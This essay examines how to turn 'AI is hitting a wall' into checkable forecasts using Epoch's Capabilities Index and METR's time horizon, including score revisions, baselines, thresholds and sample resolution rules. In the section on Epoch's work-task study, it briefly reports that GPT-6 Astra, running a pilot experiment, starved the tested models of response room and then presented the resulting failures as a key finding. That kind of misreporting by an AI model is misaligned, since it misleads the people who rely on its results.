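*The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, so a forecast that the year's record would stay below 166.2 had already failed. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index with reported scores of about 174. The trend for that date was about 168 and the top of the interval was about 174, which suggests that progress outpaced the trend. But Epoch had changed the index in the meantime, so the scores are not strictly comparable with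 the trend.

### When old scores change

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about three points without OpenAI releasing a new version of it. Lee put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October their scores were 169 and 166. If the threshold were 166.2, Astra's first score could have been on either side of it because of rounding, but the later score was clearly above it. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the trend's pace.

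Epoch AI warns in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that scores may shift even for models with no new results, because the fit uses all the data together. In July, Epoch added seven benchmarks to the index, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The newest benchmarks also tend to look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results correct this, which can change the scores of the best models, the ones that matter for a stall forecast.

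The method can change too. On 4 November, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version intended to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) had raised a problem with perfect scores. The problem probably arises because the basic formula can produce a score of 100% only if the model's ability is infinite, so a statistician may have to replace the 100% with something slightly lower. On the invented tests above, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the ability implied by that one result by almost 14 index points. Results on other benchmarks would dilute the effect, but an index still doesn't completely escape the ceiling problem.

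We can get a rough idea of how far old scores move by converting the abilities in the December 2025 paper into index points and comparing them with the data from September 2026. (Some of the differences may come from the settings at which Epoch tested each model.)

| Model | December 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
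| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

No score moved by more than 2.3 points, but o1-mini and GPT-4.5 swapped places, and the gap between o1-mini and o1 grew from about 3 points to 6. The much larger gap between GPT-4 and o3 shrank only from 21.7 points to 20.9. A forecast about the gain over a long period is therefore safer than one about the gap between two neighbouring models.

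As with METR's time horizon, a forecaster can protect against most of this by taking the starting and final records from the same version, here a single data file. The forecast should name the version of the index and the date when the judge will download the file, and the judge should archive the file so that others can check the result. The file from the start of the period is also worth archiving, because it shows what the forecaster knew. Epoch has also published the code for the 2025 paper, so a forecast tied to that version could still be judged if Epoch stopped using it, as long as somebody still collected the benchmark results.

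Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* does specify which version of the scores to use, the most recent official one at the end of the year. But traders bet on the level of the score, in bands of five points, so a three-point revision could move a model into the next band. If the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them as seems appropriate, so traders have to predict the resolver's judgement as well as AI progress.

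A forecast about the gain instead of the level still works if Epoch moves every score by the same amount. It doesn't work if Epoch stretches the scale, and Epoch says it may revisit the two fixed points. A ratio handles both changes. For example, a forecast could count 2027 as a stall if the record rises by less than 35% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in the same file. That gap is now 20 points, so the threshold is 7 points, half the recent yearly pace. If Epoch put the two models at 100 and 200 instead, the threshold would become 35 points and the forecast would resolve the same way.

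### What goes into the index

The general score can hide large differences between fields. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra led the general index by two points, and an index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests might have reversed the order.

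Epoch chooses the benchmarks in its index, though it doesn't set their weights by hand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. The paper also says that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It cites an analysis that found two main patterns in benchmark results. One was roughly general ability, and the other was "Claudiness", the combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

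A sceptic who expects a stall in software engineering should therefore use the software score. Someone making a claim about AI in general can use the general score but should publish the list of benchmarks it is built from. If the list changes during the period, the judge can recalculate the gain using only the benchmarks on both lists, and treat the forecast as unresolved if the two gains lead to different verdicts. The benchmarks on both lists may be too easy by the end, so this check should apply only if the best models still score below, say, 90% on several of them.

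Fields with no benchmark remain invisible, because no reweighting can reveal a stall in work that nobody tests.

### How much is a point worth?

Few readers would know whether a gain of seven points in a year was large or small. Epoch AI says that scores on the index are meaningful only in comparisons between models. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 7 points a year is a doubling every 8.6 months. In the 2025 paper, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but the relationship may not hold for much more capable models.

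GPT-5 scores about 24 points above the original GPT-4. At 7 points a year, AI would still make another jump of that size in less than three and a half years, and many people would hesitate to call that a wall. A forecaster should include a comparison like this so that readers know what the threshold means. The judge should ignore it, because a second scale would give people another way to dispute the result.

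The index is linear in the sense that a ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But that equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed, and the value of a ten-point gain to users may vary greatly. A model that goes from nearly finishing a job to finishing it may become far more useful while gaining only a few points.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

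*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt at each task, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements, and a model's score was the share it met. A task counted as fit to automate only if a model scored 100%.

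Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra was three points ahead on the index that month. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still counts as failing the task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

The disagreement was larger in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points on Epoch's work tasks and OpenAI's gained none, even though OpenAI's index score rose by about five points.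 A stall forecast about OpenAI alone could have been judged right or wrong, depending on the measure.

The 17-point gap is weak evidence about work in general, since the test covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation. The test is also a poor way to measure a stall over several years, because its tasks can change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If the staff keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over one job after another, which is the same problem the five-benchmark question had. A forecast that uses a work test needs a fixed list of tasks that still counts the ones models have mastered.

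Different tests of real work can also give conflicting results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering. A forecaster who promises to check "a measure of real work" without naming one could choose whichever gives the answer they prefer.

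The index is also noisy enough to show changes of pace that never happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes simulations of steady progress in which an automatic search for a sudden acceleration still found one 38% of the time on average. A search for slowdowns would probably have a similar problem. Fixing the start and end dates in advance avoids searching for the most dramatic break, but noise can still make a single reading misleading.

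A forecast can therefore require a second, named measure to fall below its own threshold before a stall counts. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a stall when nothing has slowed, and their errors are independent, the chance that both will is 1 in 400. The ECI and METR's time horizon depend on similar skills and often on the same models, so the actual chance is higher, though still no more than 5%.

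METR's time horizon is probably the best second measure for a forecast about rates, because it has years of history. The forecaster must also specify what happens if the two measures disagree. The simplest rule is to count the stall forecast as wrong in that case, because it was a forecast that both would slow. A real stall is then more likely to go uncounted, so a sceptic who adopts the rule should give the forecast a lower probability than one based on the index alone.

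## How much slower, and for how long, before it counts as a stall?

A forecaster who has chosen a measure still has to turn the word "stall" into three numbers. The baseline is the rate of progress that counts as normal. The threshold is the fraction of that rate below which progress counts as stalled, and the period is the time over which a judge measures the gain. With a baseline of $r$ points a year, a threshold of $\theta$ and a period of $P$ years, progress has stalled if

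$$\text{gain} < \theta \times r \times P.$$

If the baseline is 14 points a year, the threshold is half that rate and the period is six months, then a gain of less than 3.5 points over the period counts as a stall. Changing any one of these numbers can change whether the same data count as a stall.

### Which years count as normal?

Suppose the record on the ECI rises by 5 points in 2027, and the threshold is half the baseline. The baselines below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data and, for the two that begin before 2023, from an older dataset that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021.

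| Baseline | Points a year | Half of that | Is a 5-point year a stall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 3 | No |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, March 2022 to March 2023 | 7.2 | 3.6 | No |
| GLaM to GPT-4, December 2021 to March 2023 | 13.4 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 7 | Yes |

The two middle rows end with the same model and begin three months apart. GLaM, a Google model, scored 109.0, and GPT-3.5 scored 118.6, so including that jump nearly doubles the baseline. Scores that old come from few benchmarks (the interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116), so they are a poor basis for a forecast.

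If the fast years since 2024 count as normal, a return to the pace of 2023 counts as a stall. The same applies to METR's time horizon, which according to Faisal has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Half that pace would be a doubling every 7.2 months, almost exactly the trend METR reported in 2025, which hardly anyone called a stall.

A forecaster should therefore give the baseline as a number or tie it to fixed dates, as Mowshowitz's market does with 2021 to 2023. A forecaster who uses "stall" to mean a sharper slowdown than a return to the old pace can also lower the threshold. If the baseline is 14 points a year and the threshold is a quarter of that, a year counts as a stall only if the gain is less than 3.5 points.

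### GPT-4's long lead

GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored 126.2, and no model beat it for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. By Epoch AI's count, the longest lead since then was o1's, at 98 days (104 by the release dates in the September data), and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

A judge applying a twelve-month rule on 14 March 2024 would have found a gain of 0.3 points, about 4% of the 7.2 points gained in the previous year. That is a stall by any reasonable threshold. But Epoch's best estimate is that progress sped up on 8 April 2024, 25 days later.

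Requiring clear evidence of progress would have made the false alarm last longer. Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and Claude 3 Opus's lead of 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The first models whose 90% intervals lie entirely above GPT-4's are o1-mini and o1-preview, released 548 days after GPT-4.

Over a two-year period, the verdict is the opposite, "no stall". On 14 March 2025 the record was o1's 142.7, a gain of 16.5 points since GPT-4, or 8.2 a year, which is faster than the 7.2-point baseline. The verdict would be the same if the judge excluded reasoning models, because GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6 by then, a gain of 5.7 points a year, or about four-fifths of the baseline. But if a stall really had started with GPT-4, nobody using this rule could have confirmed it before March 2025.

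The verdict also depends on the exact day the period begins. In Epoch's extended data, the record rose 0.8 points in the twelve months starting on 14 March 2023. If the period starts one day earlier, before GPT-4's release, the gain is 8.0 points, because the starting record is then GPT-3.5's.

One remedy is to draw a straight line from each record to the next and read the starting and final values off those lines. Epoch AI used this as one of four ways to prepare its data for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. For GPT-4's year, this method gives a gain of about 1 point from either starting day, so the verdict no longer depends on a single day. However, the judge has to wait for the first record after the period ends, and the twelve-month rule still raises a false alarm.

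### False alarms and late verdicts

A longer period produces fewer false alarms but delays the verdict. The years since the first reasoning models are a good test because the ECI shows no sustained slowdown in them. The table below counts how many periods of each length would have looked like a stall, using the record on the first day of each month from October 2024 to September 2026 and a threshold of half the baseline of 14 points a year.

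| Period | False alarms | Delay if progress stops completely | Delay if progress falls to a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 of 23 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 months | 3 of 21 | 6 weeks | 2 months |
| 6 months | 1 of 18 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 0 of 12 | 6 months | 8 months |

The delays assume that someone checks the most recent $P$ years continually and that progress is otherwise smooth. If the pace falls to a fraction $q$ of the baseline, then after a time $s$ the gain over the last $P$ years is $r(P-s) + qrs$. This drops below half the normal gain when

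$$s > \frac{P}{2(1-q)}.$$

For a complete stop, $q = 0$ and the delay is half the period. If the pace only falls to just under half, the delay is almost the whole period.

The absence of false alarms in 12 periods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the periods overlap heavily and Epoch fitted the 14-point baseline to the same models. The twelve-month rule also failed in GPT-4's year, when leading models arrived much less often. At the recent median gap of seven weeks between records, twelve months contain about seven new records, compared with one in 2023. A forecaster should choose a period that covers several typical gaps, and lengthen it if releases are likely to become rarer.

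The acceptable delay depends on what the forecast is for. An investor may prefer a six-month rule and tolerate a few false alarms. Two people settling an argument can wait two years, and they could publish a provisional reading every six months until then.

### Testing for a change of rate

Comparing two records wastes most of the data, because it ignores every model in between. A statistical test for a change of rate uses all the record-setting models. It asks whether two joined lines describe them better than one:

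$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

Here $y$ is the record score, $t$ is time and $\tau$ is the date of the break. The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it.

Epoch AI fitted this to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

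Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more adjustable numbers. Epoch therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each extra adjustable number. Lower scores are better. Two lines scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while one line scored 48.8 and 50.4. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

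There is good evidence that progress sped up, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. GPT-4's flat year probably helps explain the best estimate of the date, because a bend fits best where a sharp rise immediately follows a flat stretch.

Epoch AI later ran a harder test, comparing eight curves, and found an acceleration on every measure except the WeirdML V2 coding index. Epoch scored each curve on how well it predicted the six months after a given date, then moved the date forward and repeated the scoring. A curve that fits the past only because it is flexible tends to do badly at this. Several smoothly accelerating curves did well, as did the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the test can't determine the growth rate.

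A slowdown would show up in the joined-lines test as a negative $c$, but the method needs some changes before anyone relies on it to detect one. Epoch constrained several of its eight curves, including the quadratic, so that they could only bend upwards. A fair test for a stall has to include curves that flatten.

The choice of data matters even more. If the fit uses only record-setting models, a complete stop in progress adds no new points and leaves the fitted line as steep as before. The judge should instead include every major release or carry the current record forward day by day, which is another of Epoch's four ways of preparing the data.

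A forecaster can also fix $\tau$ in advance as the first day of the forecast, which avoids the false alarms that come from searching for a break. In the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, such a search usually detected a real doubling of pace within two or three months, but raising the noise from half to four times its normal level made detection take about four times as long. When Ho and his co-authors ran the same search on real scores, they found a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, just short of their twofold threshold, so a strict judge would not have counted it.

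Epoch's prediction interval gives a rough idea of how soon a slowdown would become visible. In June 2026 the lower end of the interval was about 3 points below the trend, and the gap was widening by a little over 1 point a year. If the pace had halved that month, new records would have fallen another 7 points behind the trend each year, and a typical record would have dropped below the interval after about six months.

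### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

A straight line with a bend in it is not the only alternative to steady growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, passes a turning point where it is steepest, and then levels off at a ceiling:

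$$h(t) = \frac{H}{1 + e^{-k(t-\tau)}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $H$ is the ceiling and $\tau$ is the turning point. The fitted value of $\tau$ was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Progress continues past the turning point, but by then percentage growth has fallen to half its early rate, because the growth rate of $h$ is $k(1 - h/H)$ and $h$ is half of $H$ at that point. If the S-curve was right, the time horizon's growth had already slowed to the usual threshold for a stall by June 2025.

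The S-curve's root-mean-square error against the measured horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes counts for far more than a 100% error on GPT-4's 5, so a handful of recent models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

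They also proposed a model with two waves, one for base models and one for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1 \times \text{base} \times (1 + \gamma_2 \times \text{reasoning})$$

The base and reasoning waves each follow an S-curve. The base wave reached its turning point on 21 November 2024, and the model's estimate for the reasoning wave is 6 June 2026. Because the waves multiply, a new one can keep the total growing after an older one has flattened. In a simplified version with $k$ waves, each grows like $e^t$ before any has turned, so their product grows like $e^{kt}$. Each wave that levels off removes one factor of $e^t$, and once the last has turned, the product levels off too. This resembles the envelope curve that technology forecasters draw through successive S-curves.

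### METR's reply, and the measurements since

In response to proposals for S-curves, METR says that it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the left-hand side of an S-curve hardly determines the ceiling, so small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

The mathematics supports this. Well before the turning point, the formula is almost exactly

$$h(t) \approx H e^{-k\tau} \times e^{kt},$$

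so the data determine only the product $He^{-k\tau}$. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling ten times as high fits nearly as well with a turning point 23 months later. Even at the turning point, the S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential it started on, and METR's intervals often extend that far in each direction.

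According to Ge and colleagues, METR also fitted an S-curve in its 2025 paper and found a turning point far in the future. But the argument applies to both sides, because if the data can't show where a ceiling is, they also can't rule out one just ahead.

Later measurements can test the predicted ceiling. At the turning point, 6 June 2025, the time horizon is half the ceiling. The records on either side of that date were o3's 91 minutes and Grok 4's 110 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes.

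| Model | METR's figure published | Time horizon | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 289 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours, after correction | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.8 times |
| Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra | 20 November 2026 | About a working week | About 12 times |

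The Opus 4.5 figure was available seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February, but the fit doesn't include it. On its own it would not have refuted the S-curve, because the low end of its interval was 109 minutes. METR's change of tasks in January raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Raising the S-curve's ceiling in proportion would put it at around 310 minutes, which is still far below 16 hours, so the single S-curve was wrong.

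The two-wave model has lasted longer because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would have grown to between five and six hours by July and about nine hours by November. The record passed both figures well before those dates. The exponential that Ge and colleagues criticised was therefore also wrong, but because it was too slow.

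The November figures also show no sign of the plateau. They don't fully refute the two-wave model, because it predicts a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and the paper leaves it to others to judge how likely one is. A defender could rescue the model by attributing everything since July to a third wave, just as a defender of a wall claim can rescue it by saying "it was only about pretraining".

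Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile the exponential ones were. They also recommended checking later which model had predicted better. For that check to produce a score, a paper of this kind would have to state in advance:

- **A range for a date.** The fitted curve should come with a probability distribution for the record on, say, 1 December 2026, including the uncertainty in the ceiling. A turning point is hard to score, because its estimated date moves whenever someone refits the curve.
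- **The same for its rival.** The exponential needs its own distribution for the same date and the same version of METR's tasks. Whichever gave the higher probability to the measured result did better, and the difference between minutes and logarithms no longer matters.
- **A test for a new wave.** The paper should describe what would count as a third technology, and who decides, before anyone knows whether growth has continued.
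- **The chance of a new wave.** Without that number, "progress will plateau unless there is a breakthrough" fits a plateau and continued growth equally well.

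## What does a complete stall forecast look like, and does it survive a change of method?

The sentence "AI is hitting a wall" can become at least three different forecasts:

- An outcome claim: during 2027, the best AI systems will improve at less than half their recent pace.
- A method claim: during 2027, the best language models that answer without reasoning first will improve at less than half their past pace.
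- A conditional outcome claim: if the AI chips sold in 2027 have at least twice the computing power of those sold in 2026, the best AI systems will still improve at less than half their recent pace in 2028.

These three are illustrations, and no forecasting organisation uses them as a template. Their layout is close to Metaculus' *Question Template*, which asks for a one-sentence title, a paragraph of context, resolution criteria, a primary and a secondary source, and optional fine print. Here is the fine print:

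| | Outcome claim | Method claim | Conditional outcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any AI system, whatever the technique | Language models that do no reasoning before they answer | Any AI system, whatever the technique |
| Condition | None | None | Chip sales at least double in 2027, by Epoch AI's estimates on 30 June 2028 |
| Measure | Record general score on the ECI | Record ECI score within the class | Record general score on the ECI |
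| Version | Epoch AI's data file of 30 June 2028, for both ends | The same file | The file of 30 June 2029, for both ends |
| Baseline | 14 points a year | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Threshold | A gain below 35% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, now 7 points | A gain below 15% of that gap, now 3 points | As for the outcome claim |
| Period | 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 | The same | 31 December 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
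| Which models count | Public models, plus unreleased ones with published scores on at least four of the index's benchmarks | Public models whose documentation says they do no reasoning first in the mode tested | As for the outcome claim |
| Cost cap | $75 a task | $75 a task | $75 a task |
| Fallback rule | If the index ends or saturates, a stall means that METR's time horizon grows less than 3.2-fold | None | As for the outcome claim |
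| Void if | Neither measure gives a result | Five named developers release no such model for six months, unless the gain has already reached the threshold | The condition fails, or neither measure gives a result |
| Judge | A named outsider, with a named substitute | The same | The same |

The forecaster adds a probability to each claim. The conditional claim needs three: the chance that the condition holds, the chance of a stall if it holds, and the chance of a stall if it doesn't.

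If the record is still about 174 at the end of December 2026, a model will have to reach about 181 during 2027 to prove the outcome claim wrong. The fallback rule's 3.2-fold growth is also half the recent pace. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year, and half as many doublings give $2^{1.67} \approx 3.2$.

### Why the fine print says what it does

The forecast has to specify that Epoch's figure settles the result, even if someone thinks the figure is wrong. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions says that it assumes a question is about the true answer, not what the named source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. That is sensible for most questions, but people who dislike the result of a stall forecast can always argue that the index misjudged the true rate of progress, which reopens the dispute over whether AI has hit a wall.

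A forecast needs to name a source for its scores as well as a benchmark, because the set-up can change a score greatly. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the foundation behind the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. The judge therefore takes scores from Epoch's file and ignores launch announcements.

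The cost cap is based on figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's own index, at $3.26 a task compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. The $75 cap is about ten times the higher figure, so it excludes only very expensive systems. Models with no published cost also count.

The index has no maximum score, but its benchmarks do, so the fallback rule needs a definition of saturation. Epoch AI calculates a score for a single field, such as mathematics, only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. A forecaster can use the same test in the outcome claim but require four benchmarks, the minimum number of results Epoch requires for a general score. The index has saturated if the final record-holder scores in that range on fewer than four. This could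 happen quickly, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra saturated three tests at once, in mathematics, abstract puzzles and cybersecurity.

Unreleased models count at both the start and the end of the period. Anthropic already had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored well above its best public one. If the starting record left that model out and Anthropic released it in 2027, the judge would count an improvement made in 2026 as progress in 2027.

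### Six possible futures

"True" in the table below means that the predicted stall happened. An asterisk marks a verdict on which two competent judges could still disagree.

| What happens | Outcome claim | Method claim | Conditional outcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining flattens, and another method carries on | False | True* | False |
| All current methods flatten, and a new one takes off in February 2028 | True | True | False |
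| Growth in computing power halves | Could go either way | Could go either way | Void, and the forecast for the other branch counts |
| The index saturates | METR's time horizon decides | Still decided by the index | METR's time horizon decides |
| Laboratories withhold their best models, and public ones stop improving | False if they publish enough scores, otherwise true* | True | False if they publish enough scores, otherwise true* |
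| AI speeds up research | False | False if this class improves too, void if developers drop it | False |

The first two rows involve changes of method, and the outcome claim can be clearly judged in both. In the second row, a new method arrives two months after the period ends. An optimist can't use it to refute the outcome claim, just as a sceptic couldn't have discounted it if it had arrived in November 2027. The conditional claim fails because it covers 2028. A sceptic who had made both predictions would have been right that progress would stall but wrong about how long.

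The method claim has an asterisk in the first row because the replacement might also answer without a separate reasoning stage. If a developer built a new kind of network that did the equivalent of reasoning internally, it could be documented as a model that does no reasoning first. Its gains would then refute a prediction about models it has little in common with. The forecaster could exclude models not trained "mainly" to predict text, but the judge would have to decide what "mainly" means. The pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish would be a more direct measure, if they keep publishing it.

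When growth in computing power halves, chip sales grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, since $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. If progress is proportional to compute growth, the record gains about 7 points, which is the threshold. Small errors in the scores would then determine whether the outcome claim is judged true or false, whereas the conditional claim would no longer apply and the forecast for the other branch would replace it.

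Saturation affects the method claim least. No model in its class scored above the low 140s in Epoch's September data, so tests that are too easy for the record-holders can still measure models in this class.

The weakest rule is the one for withheld models. A developer that publishes only four scores can choose the four that look best. Epoch AI reduces this problem for public models by running its own tests, but it can't test a model it has no access to. A developer may also calculate its own index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's approach, the company combined internal benchmarks with public ones when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. A score on Anthropic's version can't replace a score on Epoch's, so the judge would need results on the individual public benchmarks.

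The condition in the last row covers only chips, so the forecast need not discount what AI researchers contribute, even if a sceptic counts them as an extra input.

### The wall claim of November 2024, scored again

Suppose that on 15 November 2024 a sceptic had responded to the Reuters report about pretraining by publishing the outcome claim, covering the following twelve months.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record on that day was 136.6, set by o1-mini. Twelve months later it was 150.3, set by GPT-5 Pro. The gain of 13.65 points was nearly twice the threshold of 7, so the forecast fails. It would have come true only if the sceptic had defined a stall as a gain of less than about 13.7 points a year, which is almost the full recent pace.

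Small errors in the scores wouldn't change the result. The 90% interval for o1-mini ends at 138.0 and the one for GPT-5 Pro starts at 148.9, so the gain is at least 10.9 points if both scores lie within their intervals. A slightly later period would have been worse for the sceptic, because Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 on 18 November 2025.

A baseline of 14 points a year is unfair to a forecaster in 2024, who could not have known how fast reasoning models would improve. Between GPT-4's release and mid-November 2024, the record had risen by about 6.2 points a year. Half of that rate gives a threshold of 3.1 points, and o1 would have refuted the forecast within five weeks by gaining 6.0. With a threshold of 7, half of the 14-point baseline, the forecast would have held until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out at the end of March 2025.

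The method claim is harder to score. The record for non-reasoning models rose from 134.3 to 137.6 before Epoch's class closed in February 2025. If the judge classifies later models individually, Kimi K2 brings it to 140.6. The verdict also depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for non-reasoning models | Threshold | Epoch's class, closed in February 2025 | Class that includes Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
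| 6 points a year, Epoch's fitted trend | 3 points | False, by 0.3 points | False, by 3.3 points |
| 8.1 points, the gain over the previous twelve months | 4.05 points | Void | False, by 2.2 points |

None of the four verdicts is "true", but they are only weak evidence against the sceptic. A margin of 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Kimi K2's interval goes down to 137.4, which would be a gain of only 3.1 points. Kimi K2 is also an open-weight model, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of such models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. All these scores combine pretraining and post-training, while the remark in Reuters was about pretraining alone. It is fairest to call the method claim undecided.

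A judge who used Epoch's class and the higher baseline, but had no void rule, would have kept the record at 137.6 until November 2025 and declared a stall.

### What a forecaster could have used in 2024

Nobody could have written these exact forecasts in November 2024, because neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon had been published. A forecaster would have had to rely on individual benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A new, difficult benchmark could therefore probably have lasted for a one-year forecast, but not a five-year one.

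One workable version would have named five tests on which the best model scored below 50%, and defined a stall as the best score rising by fewer than 10 percentage points on at least three of them. This is cruder than an index, because 10 points may be easy to gain on one test and hard on another. But it would have kept people from waiting a month and then choosing whichever of mathematics, English or CORE-Bench suited their argument.

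The forecaster could also have arranged for experts to give the best models of both years the same new tasks in November 2025 and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. This comparison needs no index, but someone has to pay the experts and keep the older model available.

A critic who scores a 2024 claim with a 2025 index could use hindsight to pick the measure that makes the sceptic look worst. The choice makes little difference here, because even on the WeirdML V2 coding index, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, a single straight line fitted the whole period best, so progress had not stalled there either.

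### Do long rules put people off?

The outcome claim has a dozen clauses, and few readers will study them. Long questions can also produce worse answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. The institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was long and complex and did not remind them what they were estimating. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the major findings were unaffected.

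Metaculus recommends moving detailed rules into the fine print, and it normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The outcome claim could usually be resolved within that limit, since the judge only has to open a file and subtract one number from another. The method claim would probably take longer, because the judge has to read the documentation of every model that might hold the record.

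The Metaculus checklist also advises removing any complicating detail that doesn't make a question more insightful. A forecaster can test each clause by trying to describe a plausible future in which it changes the verdict. If nobody can describe one, the clause should be removed. The cost cap is the weakest clause by this standard. The short version that most people read must still match the rules. "AI will hit a wall in 2027" would be a misleading title for a forecast that would still come true if the record rose by 6 points.

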